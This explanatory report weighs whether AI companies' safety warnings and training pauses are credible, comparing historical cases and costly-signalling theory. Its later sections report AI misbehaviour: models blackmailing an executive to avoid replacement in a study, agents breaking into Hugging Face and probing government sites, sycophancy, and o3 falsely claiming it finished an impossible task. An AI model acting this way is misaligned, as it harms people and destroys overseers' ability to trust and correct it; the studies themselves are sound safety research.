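Brown experimented at Edison's laboratory and gave public demonstrations. In one, a dog survived 1,000 volts of direct current and then died from 330 volts of alternating current, though critics pointed out that the earlier shocks might have weakened it. In December 1888 Brown killed four calves and a horse with alternating current in front of reporters. He did not test direct current on them, so the demonstration did not show that alternating current was more dangerous. In a letter to the *New York Post* that month, Westinghouse complained that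 such reports were likely to mislead the newspaper. The following August, letters stolen from Brown's office showed that Edison's company had given him $5,000 to buy Westinghouse generators, which New York wanted for its electric chair.

In *The Dangers of Electric Lighting* (1889), Edison wrote that alternating current passing through any living body "means instantaneous death", called his own low-voltage current harmless, and said he would like to prohibit alternating current entirely. He denied that this was an argument for monopoly.

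Edison was right that alternating current was more dangerous than direct current. *Electrical safety in a hospital setting*, a modern medical review, calls it far more dangerous because it makes the muscles clench so that the victim can't let go, an effect Edison had also described. According to *Conduction of Electrical Current to and Through the Human Body*, the current's rapid reversals can also cause ventricular fibrillation, an often fatal heart rhythm.

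Edison exaggerated how deadly alternating current was. William Kemmler, the first person to die in the electric chair, was still breathing after the first jolt of it. Edison also cited nearly a hundred deaths to support his claims about several kinds of current, but in a letter to him that same month, Brown blamed high-voltage alternating current for only 40. Brown had earlier blamed Westinghouse's systems for 30 deaths, but a trade magazine that investigated could attribute at most two of them to Westinghouse.

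Edison judged the danger better than the remedy. He insisted that burying the wires would make them more dangerous, but New York forced the companies to bury them, and alternating current became the standard. By 1892 even General Electric, formed when Edison's company merged with a competitor, was selling it.

Edison probably believed most of what he wrote. In a private letter of 1886, before the campaign began, he predicted that Westinghouse would kill a customer within six months of installing a system of any size. The danger he warned about was real, so it would have been a mistake to ignore him because he sold direct current. But banning alternating current on his advice would have meant giving up a very useful technology.

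This is one famous quarrel, so it can't show how often such warnings are right. It does resemble the dispute over Amodei's essay on pacing AI, because both warnings combined real accidents with a prediction and a demand for restrictions. People could confirm the accidents at the time but could not yet know whether better engineering would make the technology safe enough.

### Google's security team

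Google's Project Zero team has looked for security flaws in widely used software, including competitors' products, since 2014. Of the flaws it reported from about 2019 to 2021, 26 percent were in Microsoft's products, 23 percent in Apple's and 16 percent in Google's own, according to CyberScoop.

Google's Project Zero team reports a flaw privately and gives the company 90 days to fix it. If the company misses the deadline, the team normally publishes the technical details. Google Project Zero (2019) justified the policy by saying that attackers regularly find the same flaws themselves, and that a deadline makes companies treat repairs as urgent.

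By July 2019, Google's Project Zero team had reported 1,585 flaws, and companies had missed the deadline for fixing 66 of them, according to Slashdot's *Google Project Zero*. Schoen (2022), a member of the team, found that fixes took 61 days on average from 2019 to 2021. Companies missed both the deadline and a short grace period for about 5 percent of flaws, including 4 of Microsoft's 80.

These figures are good evidence that the reports were accurate, since Microsoft is unlikely to have spent weeks repairing flaws that didn't exist. The 66 late repairs don't count against Project Zero, because a real flaw can take a long time to repair. But the figures don't show how much harm the flaws would have done. Companies may also treat Project Zero's reports differently from other people's. Neowin's *Google Project Zero detected the most vulnerabilities in Microsoft products recently* quotes the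 team as saying that its reports may get faster action because it threatens to publish and because companies trust it.

Competitors have complained mainly about the disclosure deadline. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reports that in January 2015 Google published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft was due to fix it, and published unrepaired flaws in Apple's products less than two weeks later. Microsoft had asked Google to wait and said that customers might suffer, but it did not deny that the flaw existed.

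Google's Project Zero says it gives no company preferential treatment, according to ITPro's *Google's Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. Its published figures could raise suspicions of bias, since they show that Google took an average of 53 days to repair a flaw in 2021, compared with 64 for Apple and 76 for Microsoft. But they also show that Linux, a free operating system, took only 15 days.

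A fixed deadline also makes it harder to time an announcement to hurt a competitor, although Google still chooses which products to examine and when to send a report. Larkfield's notice, sent shortly before Osier's launch, would look less suspicious if Larkfield had previously followed a rule of notifying competitors 30 days after any such discovery.

In July 2025 the team began announcing that a flaw exists within about a week of reporting it. The announcement names the company and product and gives the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). Outsiders still have to take the team's word for the flaw at that stage, but they know when the 90 days will end, which would make bluffing awkward for a company.

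Among AI warnings, a jailbreak report is most like a Project Zero report, because the competitor can try the jailbreak on its own model. The case of Larkfield's deleted records is less similar, because a software flaw can often be reproduced every time by following the instructions, while Larkfield's model might delete records in one run out of 5,000. A flaw caused by a training method may also take much longer than 61 days to fix.

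### Short sellers

A short seller profits when a company's share price falls. For example, the seller borrows a share, sells it for $100, buys it back after the price drops to $60, and keeps the $40 difference. Some short sellers bet against a company and then publish reports accusing it of fraud. They aren't usually its competitors, but their motive to exaggerate is at least as strong.

Alexander Ljungqvist and Wenlan Qian studied small short sellers in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?* (2016). These investors had too little money to push down the price of an overvalued share by trading alone. They succeeded by credibly disclosing what they had found, which led the company's own shareholders to sell. Shareholders have little need to trust a short seller when they can check the claims themselves, by looking up the company's filings or sending someone to see whether a factory is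 running.

The study shows that investors can believe someone who openly profits from being believed. It is weaker evidence that the accusations were true, because a false report can also lower a share price, and a short seller who closes the bet quickly could take the profit before anyone corrects the report. A short seller who keeps the bet open risks losing money if the price recovers.

Authorities have upheld some short sellers' accusations and rejected others. In 2011 the short-selling firm Muddy Waters accused Sino-Forest, a timber company listed in Toronto, of hugely overstating its assets in China. Sino-Forest sought creditor protection the next year, and Ontario's securities regulator later found that it had committed fraud. In 2012 Andrew Left of Citron Research reported that the Chinese property developer Evergrande was insolvent. A Hong Kong tribunal ruled in 2016 that the report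 was false or misleading, and banned Left from the city's markets for five years.

Evergrande defaulted on its debts in 2021, and a court ordered its liquidation in 2024. Its collapse doesn't show that it was insolvent in 2012, so it can be hard to judge whether an early warning was right. Someone who warns that AI will cause a disaster "soon" could be wrong about the evidence and the date, yet still seem to have been right if a disaster happens ten years later.

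### Can listeners discount too much?

Listeners who know about a conflict of interest can also give good evidence too little weight. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested this in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012). They sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs. Each summary described a rigorous, mediocre or weak trial and named a drug company, the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH), or nobody as the funder.

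The 269 doctors who replied considered a trial less rigorous if a drug company had paid for it, even when its methods were described the same way. They also had less confidence in the results. Their odds of being willing to prescribe the drug were about half those for an NIH trial. For example, if 50 percent of doctors would prescribe a drug after an NIH trial, about 34 percent would prescribe it after an identical company-funded trial. The effect was similar for rigorous and weak trials.

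A rigorous trial roughly tripled the odds that the doctors would prescribe a drug, compared with a mediocre trial. By these figures, a rigorous company-funded trial would still have persuaded more doctors than a mediocre NIH-funded one.

The antipsychotic trials show that the doctors had some reason to discount even rigorous trials. A trial can be large, randomised and blinded and still give the competitor's drug at the wrong dose, and a short summary might not reveal this. But good methods do rule out some ways to tilt a trial, so the doctors should have discounted the rigorous trials less than the weak ones. They apparently didn't, which suggests that many were reacting to the funder's name.

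These doctors had nothing to gain from disbelieving a company. Osier does, so its discount may well be larger than theirs.

### Motive or ease of checking?

| Warner | Possible gain | Main evidence | How much held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name drug makers | Later competition from generics | Scientific and legal arguments to the FDA | 8 percent of decisions were grants, or 24 percent counting every partial success |
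| Sponsors of antipsychotic trials | Sales taken from a competing drug | Trials the sponsor designed | 90 percent favoured the sponsor, and some contradicted each other |
| Edison | Limits on a cheaper system | Accidents and animal experiments | The danger was real, but the ban was unnecessary |
| Google's Project Zero | Embarrassment for competitors | Technical reports that the recipient can test | About 96 percent fixed by the deadline |
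| Short sellers | A fall in the share price | Documents and investigations | Mixed, with no overall rate |

Motive explains some of this. Project Zero also reports flaws in Google's products, and its researchers' jobs presumably don't depend on how well Microsoft does. A brand-name drug maker has far more to gain or lose from a single petition. But short sellers have as direct an interest as anyone in the table, and investors still have good reason to read their reports.

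Ease of checking explains more, though the drug petitions show that it isn't enough. The FDA employs experts, has to answer every petition, and rejected most of them, yet the companies kept filing. Filing could still be profitable because a petition could delay a generic before the FDA rejected it. Suppose a petition costs $500,000 and has a 10 percent chance of delaying a generic by 30 days. For a drug that sells $2.5 million a day, the petition protects an average of $7.5 million in sales, even if the FDA is certain to reject it. By contrast, if Google reported a nonexistent flaw in Microsoft's software, Microsoft's engineers would fail to find it, and Google would gain nothing and hurt its reputation.

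The accuracy of a competitor's warning therefore seems to depend mostly on whether anyone can check the claim before the competitor benefits from it. Five cases that differ in so many other ways can't prove this, but it fits them better than motive does. It also fits the theory of verifiable evidence, in which a self-interested speaker reveals more when the listener can check.

Larkfield could gain a six-week delay to Osier's launch. If Osier can test its own model within nine days, Larkfield gains little by exaggerating. If the test takes three months, Larkfield is more like a brand-name drug maker whose patent is about to expire. Industry-wide warnings, such as Amodei's forecast about swarms of AI agents, are even harder to check in time.

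Neither the 8 percent from the drug petitions nor the 96 percent from Google is a good estimate of the chance that Larkfield is right, because most of these competitors were attacking another company's product, while Larkfield is reporting a fault in its own. The lead at Osier can learn more by asking Osier's engineers how long the test would take.

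## Does a warning become credible when it costs the company that gives it?

A warning becomes more credible when the company backs it with an action that would lose money for anyone who didn't believe it. Economists call such an action a *costly signal*. Michael Spence worked out the idea in 1973, using education as his example. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able applicants would find it too hard to finish.

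The size of the cost matters, because a company that doesn't believe its own warning will still accept the cost if it expects to gain more from being believed. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training or held back models in 2026, but outsiders can't easily tell how much those decisions cost the companies.

### When would only a sincere company wait?

Suppose Larkfield postpones its own launch because of the deleted records. Being believed is worth $30 million to it. Waiting costs $50 million if Larkfield thinks its model is safe, but only $10 million if it thinks the model is dangerous. Larkfield would therefore lose $20 million overall by waiting if it thought the model was safe, and gain $20 million if it thought the model was dangerous. It would wait only in the second case, so Osier's safety lead can infer from the delay that Larkfield believes its own warning.

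Delaying a launch costs a company less if it is worried about safety, because it expects the delay to help it avoid an accident. A worried company and an unworried one would each lose $50 million in sales by waiting. But if the worried company thinks launching now has a 10 percent chance of causing a $400 million accident, and expects to fix the fault while it waits, the delay also saves it $40 million on average, which reduces its expected net cost to $10 million.

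If being believed is worth $60 million, the company that thinks its model safe also comes out ahead, by $10 million. Both companies wait and the delay proves nothing, although $50 million in sales really has gone. If being believed is worth only $5 million, neither waits, and a failure to wait doesn't show that Larkfield is insincere. The delay is informative only when:

cost of waiting if the company believes its warning < value of being believed < cost of waiting if it doesn't

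This condition is harder to meet when other people would suffer most of the damage. If customers and the public would bear three quarters of the $400 million, waiting saves the worried company only $10 million, and the net cost of waiting rises to $40 million. Being believed would then have to be worth between $40 million and $50 million for Osier to learn anything from the delay. If it were worth $30 million, even a sincere company would launch on time.

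The lead at Osier doesn't know exactly how much Larkfield gains from being believed. Suppose the gain has a 70 percent chance of being $30 million and a 30 percent chance of being $60 million. In the original example, a sincere Larkfield would always wait and an insincere one would wait 30 percent of the time. If the lead initially thought the two equally likely, the delay would raise the chance that Larkfield is sincere from 50 to 77 percent.

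### Four kinds of cost

In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon described sinking costs and tying hands, two ways a government can make a threat believable by attaching a cost to it. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more by sorting costs according to when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what the sender does later. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The examples in this table are adapted from that report.

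| Mechanism | When the company pays | Does the cost depend on later conduct? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Larkfield builds a $50 million testing laboratory |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Larkfield commits itself to three years of outside inspections |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | Larkfield publicly promises not to launch until its model passes a test |
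| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it recovers some of the money by keeping its word | Larkfield designs a model that is easier to inspect, and saves on testing if it carries out the inspections it promised |

Most real signals mix several kinds of cost. In Quek's example, the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend the host country. Construction is a sunk cost, and maintenance is an installment cost. A company that postpones an AI launch loses sales every week, and if it has promised to wait, launching early would also put its reputation at risk.

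Installments are weaker than sunk costs in that the sender may stop paying them. Larkfield could cancel the inspections after a year, so the lead should check the contract for a cancellation penalty. A public promise is only as strong as the punishment for breaking it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It was criticized for this, but evidently preferred the criticism to keeping the commitments.

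Quek also ran experiments on how credible people find each kind of signal. A small sunk, installment or tied-hands cost was no more convincing than a free message, while a large one was much more convincing. Only reducible costs helped even when they were small. The theory concerns disputes between states, and AI executives may judge signals differently, but the results suggest that a token sacrifice usually won't make a warning more credible.

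Even a large sacrifice can be unconvincing when the prize is much larger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government could make large sacrifices to look restrained, wait until it had the advantage, and then break its word. A company could do the same. If Larkfield expected the winner of the AI race to earn $1 trillion, a good reputation that raised its chance of winning by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion, so it would willingly give up $50 million to get one.

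Patell and Guest add that intentions can change, because governments replace personnel and people change their minds. A delay in 2026 is therefore evidence about the people who ran the company that year.

### The first Claude and OpenAI's board

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 but did not release it publicly until March 2023, months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company said it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI capabilities. *Decoding Intentions* treated the delay as a costly signal of restraint and the lost revenue as an installment cost.

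The report also gave OpenAI some credit for publishing a system card for GPT-4, a long document about the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. But the report argued that the release of ChatGPT, which had sent competitors hurrying to catch up, had overshadowed the system card's message.

Anthropic put its explanation for the delay in the middle of a long page on its website, where hardly anyone saw it. This made the delay a poor signal, but it also makes the explanation more believable, because a company that had waited for publicity would presumably have publicised its explanation. A rival could still suspect that Anthropic, then about a year old, waited because it wasn't ready to run a product for millions of people.

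Toner was a member of OpenAI's board when the report came out. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her about it because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. According to the newspaper, he also told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the report as an academic paper. Senior people at OpenAI then discussed whether she should leave the board, and Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to push her out.

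On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. The directors had other complaints about Altman, so the report probably wasn't the main reason they dismissed him.

Altman was right that a director's criticism carries extra weight. If Anthropic had called its own delay more responsible than OpenAI's conduct, readers might have discounted the comparison because Anthropic stood to gain from it. Toner helped to govern OpenAI and had no obvious commercial reason to favour its competitor. Making the comparison also got her into trouble with Altman, though this alone doesn't make it correct.

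### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August 2026 after its models attacked Hugging Face. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* also attributes the pause to tests suggesting that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" hacking abilities.

The pause probably cost OpenAI little in immediate sales. Altman said that new models were still coming soon and that the delay would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). Astra was out by September 11. OpenAI's new monitoring may prove more expensive. The company estimated that it takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors, an expense that will continue for as long as the monitoring runs.

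Liu also reports that online commenters asked how anyone outside OpenAI could tell whether it had met its own safety standards. One wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety whenever a training run went badly, an excuse that outsiders would find hard to tell from a real safety concern.

On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Within hours it paused training again, this time of its latest models. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI itself judged whether it had met this condition.

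A company that thought the danger was small might also have paused in September. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, and another incident during training would have been very embarrassing. Axios reports that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause the first time. If a company has little choice, its action is weak evidence of what it believes.

OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. Chips that aren't training a model can often serve customers, so a pause in training costs the company less during a shortage.

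On the other hand, OpenAI was under pressure not to fall behind. Its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, compared with more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and Liu cites reports that investors were disappointed. The two pauses are therefore some evidence that OpenAI was worried, though the incidents themselves are better evidence that it had reason to worry.

### Anthropic's delays

In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). Anthropic gave up almost nothing by making the proposal, so he had little reason to change his mind.

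Anthropic then made a more tangible sacrifice. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. Anthropic disclosed the pause at the start of September, apparently after the fact, so its competitors could not have checked it at the time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed both companies' pauses but asked for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

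On November 30, eleven weeks after his first essay on pacing, Amodei announced further delays. The delays differ considerably in how much they cost and how easy they are to check.

#### The training delay

Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft. No incident had prompted the delay, so he was under less pressure than Altman had been in September. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

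Rojas (2026) points out in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. If the next model would raise Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year by 10%, selling it six weeks later would cost about $750 million.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the six weeks would have passed without pretraining anyway. Anthropic might have just finished one round of pretraining, the commenter suggested, and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle. Another commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause after such a public statement. The public statement is a form of tying hands, since a lie would harm Anthropic only if someone revealed it.

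A company that thought its model harmless still wouldn't want a competitor to steal the weights, so part of the six-week delay may be ordinary protection of valuable property.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had also reassigned dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are probably harder to fake than a gap in a training schedule, because the staff know which jobs they are doing.

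#### The hold on new releases

Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei wrote that the pause had delayed some launches, and that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as calling such delays "costly".

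The hold on releases is the most direct commercial sacrifice, because Anthropic earns nothing from a finished model that customers can't buy. It is also partly visible, since anyone can see whether a new model has gone on sale. But outsiders don't know when the postponed models would otherwise have been released, so they can't work out how much Anthropic lost.

Holding a model back can also advertise it, and Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos had already raised suspicions of this. A company could also postpone a launch mainly because it feared being blamed if criminals misused the model, though that motive would at least confirm that it thought misuse was likely.

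#### The 14-day wait

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving future models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company could adopt the shorter wait to show lawmakers that the longer one is workable, whatever it believed about the danger.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14 days are hopelessly inadequate (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). He supposes that Claude would need six more generations to get from the start of rapid self-improvement to a decisive level of ability. The six waiting periods would then total 84 days.

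#### How much would these steps slow AI?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the forecasting model probably underestimates the postponement slightly.

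Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

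These estimates measure how much safety the delays might provide, not how much they cost Anthropic. A company could send a very costly signal by destroying a billion dollars, without delaying any danger. But Anthropic's loss from these delays is mainly lost progress. If six weeks without pretraining set its capabilities back by only three days, its competitors gain very little ground, and Amodei's "very substantial" looks exaggerated. The commercial loss could still be larger, since the product might arrive six weeks late.

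#### The share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company was valued at $1.5 trillion, or $83 a share, when it listed, so the $14.57 rise added about $260 billion to its value, hundreds of times the $750 million in the example above.

If the announcement caused even a hundredth of that rise, it paid for itself, and even a company that didn't believe the warning would have had reason to make it. But nobody has shown that it did. The rise may have come from rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The shares may also have been recovering anyway, since Parekh notes that they had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. Amodei couldn't have counted on a rise, because AI stocks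 had fallen after his September essay. The warning's credibility depends on what the company expected it to cost when it decided to give it, and in November Anthropic could reasonably have expected a loss.

| Action | Likely cost | Who could verify it | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Slower progress for an unannounced period | Mainly its own staff | Limiting the damage from incidents, freeing scarce chips |
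| Anthropic's training delay | A next model up to six weeks later | Its staff, and perhaps outside evaluators working inside the company | Protecting its weights from theft, a normal gap between training runs |
| Anthropic's hold on releases | Sales of finished models | Anyone can see that no model appears, but not what Anthropic had planned | Avoiding blame for misuse, advertising a powerful model |
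| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Slightly slower research | Its staff, and perhaps the same evaluators | Showing that a proposed law is workable |

Anthropic's actions are moderately good evidence that it believes its warnings. The release hold, the reassigned staff and the training delay each have an innocent or self-interested explanation, but if Anthropic privately thought its models were safe, each would need a different one. Amodei claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious.

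### A sincere company can be wrong

Even a perfect costly signal shows only that the company believes its warning, and the company may be mistaken. In the earlier example, Larkfield had a false alarm rate of 30 percent, and its notice raised the lead's estimate of a serious flaw from 10 to 25 percent. Suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from honest mistakes and 10 from opportunism. A delay that no opportunist would accept eliminates only the opportunistic false alarms, so the false alarm rate falls to 20 percent and the lead's estimate rises to 33 percent.

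If opportunism had accounted for 25 of the 30 points, the same delay would have raised the estimate to 67 percent. A sacrifice is therefore most persuasive when the company has competent researchers but a doubtful motive. A company with careless researchers can lose a great deal of money over a false warning, such as one caused by a labelling error in a test file.

The size of the sacrifice can also show roughly how worried the company is. Suppose again that Larkfield loses $50 million in sales by waiting, gains $30 million by being believed, and would bear the whole cost of a $400 million accident. It should wait only if it thinks the chance of an accident is above 5 percent, because waiting loses it a net $20 million, which is 5 percent of $400 million. The lead can use the 5 percent figure as a summary of evidence that Osier can't see, though it is still Larkfield's estimate and concerns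 Larkfield's model.

### Public and private warnings

A company also gives something up when it warns its rivals privately, because it forgoes publicity and any favourable law.

Suppose that a public warning, if believed, is worth $60 million to Larkfield: $30 million from publicity, $15 million from a favourable law and $15 million from Osier's delay. A company that thinks its model is safe would accept a delay costing $50 million to get all of that, so delaying its own launch doesn't prove that Larkfield is sincere. If Larkfield instead warns Osier privately and postpones its own launch without explaining why, it gains only the $15 million from Osier's delay. A worried company, for which waiting costs $10 million, would still do this, but an unworried one would lose $35 million. The delay would then show that Larkfield is sincere.

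Companies that exchange private warnings under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement also deal with each other repeatedly. If a member sent false alarms to five expert competitors, they would soon ignore its notices, and it would get no newspaper coverage to offset the lost credibility.

Private warnings lack some of the advantages of public ones. A broken promise does less damage to a company's reputation if only a few competitors heard it. A company could also send its most alarming notice only to the rival it most wanted to delay. If Larkfield sent the same notice to every member of the Forum, the members could compare their results, and Osier would have less reason to think it was the target.

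A company that warns privately about its own model gives up publicity, but it also avoids losing customers. Admitting in public that its model deletes records could lose Larkfield a hospital contract, while telling Osier in confidence probably wouldn't. So the lead shouldn't assume that the private warning is more sincere. A public admission that drives away customers may be the better sign of sincerity, unless the publicity is worth more to Larkfield than the customers.

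CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* observes that signals involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security. A jailbreak suits a private warning because publishing it would help attackers, and the recipient can test it immediately. A warning about a dangerous capability in Larkfield's unreleased model is harder to check, so the lead would have to rely more on Larkfield's sincerity. If members ignored such a warning, the public might never hear of it.

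Larkfield could also tell the Forum's members in March and the press in May. Osier would then have two months to test its model before Larkfield gained any publicity. The dated notice from March would make it hard to argue that Larkfield had invented the problem to spoil a launch announced in April.

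## Can the recipient reproduce the finding?

A recipient can often check a rival's warning on its own systems if the rival explains what it tested and how. If Osier's engineers run Larkfield's test on Osier's model and records disappear, it hardly matters whether Larkfield was sincere or what it gave up to appear sincere.

Suppose the safety lead gives Larkfield's word no weight and puts the chance of a serious flaw at 10 percent. Suppose also that the test catches 80 percent of serious flaws and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound models. A bad result is eight times as likely from a seriously flawed model as from a sound one, so it raises the lead's estimate from 10 to 47 percent. The calculation does not use Larkfield's false alarm rate.

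The lead still has to trust Larkfield a little, because Larkfield designed the test. If the test's instructions were so muddled that any model would delete records, Osier would reproduce the result and learn nothing about the training method, so its engineers should read the test as well as run it. They can't repeat Larkfield's experiment exactly, because they don't have access to Larkfield's model. They can only find out whether their own model behaves the same way, which is what the lead most needs to know before the launch.

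### What should a warning contain?

Larkfield's notice says only that its model "sometimes" deleted records when its surroundings looked real. A rival would need six things to check this properly, and Larkfield has more room to exaggerate with each one it leaves out.

| What the warning should give | What Larkfield could hide by leaving it out |
|---|---|
| The exact claim | "Deleted records" might mean destroying patients' files or clearing a temporary folder |
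| The model version | The model might be an unfinished one that no customer will ever use |
| The test conditions | Larkfield might have switched off safeguards, or told the model to free up space at any cost |
| The number of runs and failures | "One run in five" might mean 200 out of 1,000, or one out of five |
| A comparison case | The model might delete just as many records in obvious tests, or an older model might delete more |
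| Code or transcripts | Larkfield's grading software might have counted harmless actions as deletions |

Larkfield could truthfully report a 20 percent deletion rate whether it saw 200 deletions in 1,000 runs or one in five, so the recipient needs to know the number of runs to judge how precise the figure is. With 1,000 runs, the true rate is probably between 18 and 23 percent, but with five it could be anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 72 percent (both ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals).

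A vague description of a model version can mislead people even when nobody intends it to. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, it called one of them a "pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to go on sale. A week later it explained that the model was an internal research prototype it had never meant to release. The correction changed what a rival should expect to see on the market, but it didn't make the incident harmless, because GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part.

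Osier can use the code to run the test on its own model, and the transcripts to see what Larkfield's model actually did and whether Larkfield described it fairly. If Larkfield will share only one, the lead should ask for the code.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study of June 2025 met most of these requirements. The study tested 16 models from several developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, a model handling a company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The study measured how often each model tried to blackmail the executive.

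Anthropic released the code for its agentic misalignment study, so any developer whose model did badly could rerun the scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) called the study a critical warning for developers. The study was a poor way to attack competitors, since one of Anthropic's own models tied for the worst result.

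Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The model came across a threat and a means of blackmail within a few emails of each other, and had few other ways to protect itself. Anthropic acknowledged that this might have made blackmail unusually obvious, and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. One result suggests that the models weren't just role-playing. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. But a model's statements about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

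Rerunning the code can show whether Anthropic reported the behaviour accurately, but it can't settle the objection that the situation is contrived, because every rerun uses the same situation. Francesca Gomez used the blackmail scenario later in 2025 for a study of 10 models and 66,600 runs, and found an average blackmail rate of about 39 percent with no precautions in place. When Gomez gave the models a way to report a problem that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the rate fell to about 1 percent. Outsiders could therefore reproduce the behaviour, but a fairly simple precaution prevented most of it in this scenario. A rival could accept Anthropic's finding in full and still decide that it didn't need to delay a product.

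### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

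Each company reported some results favorable to its competitor. OpenAI found that the Claude models were best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to persuade them not to, though o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found o3 and o4-mini to be, overall, aligned as well as its own models or better, and was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than o3 to help with misuse, such as giving instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious, but they regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

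OpenAI admitted that Anthropic had found several areas where its models needed to improve. It also published part of a transcript in which o3 identified a programming task as impossible and then reported that it had completed the task. These admissions did OpenAI less harm than they might have, because it had launched GPT-5 earlier that month and could say in the same post that the new model was better.

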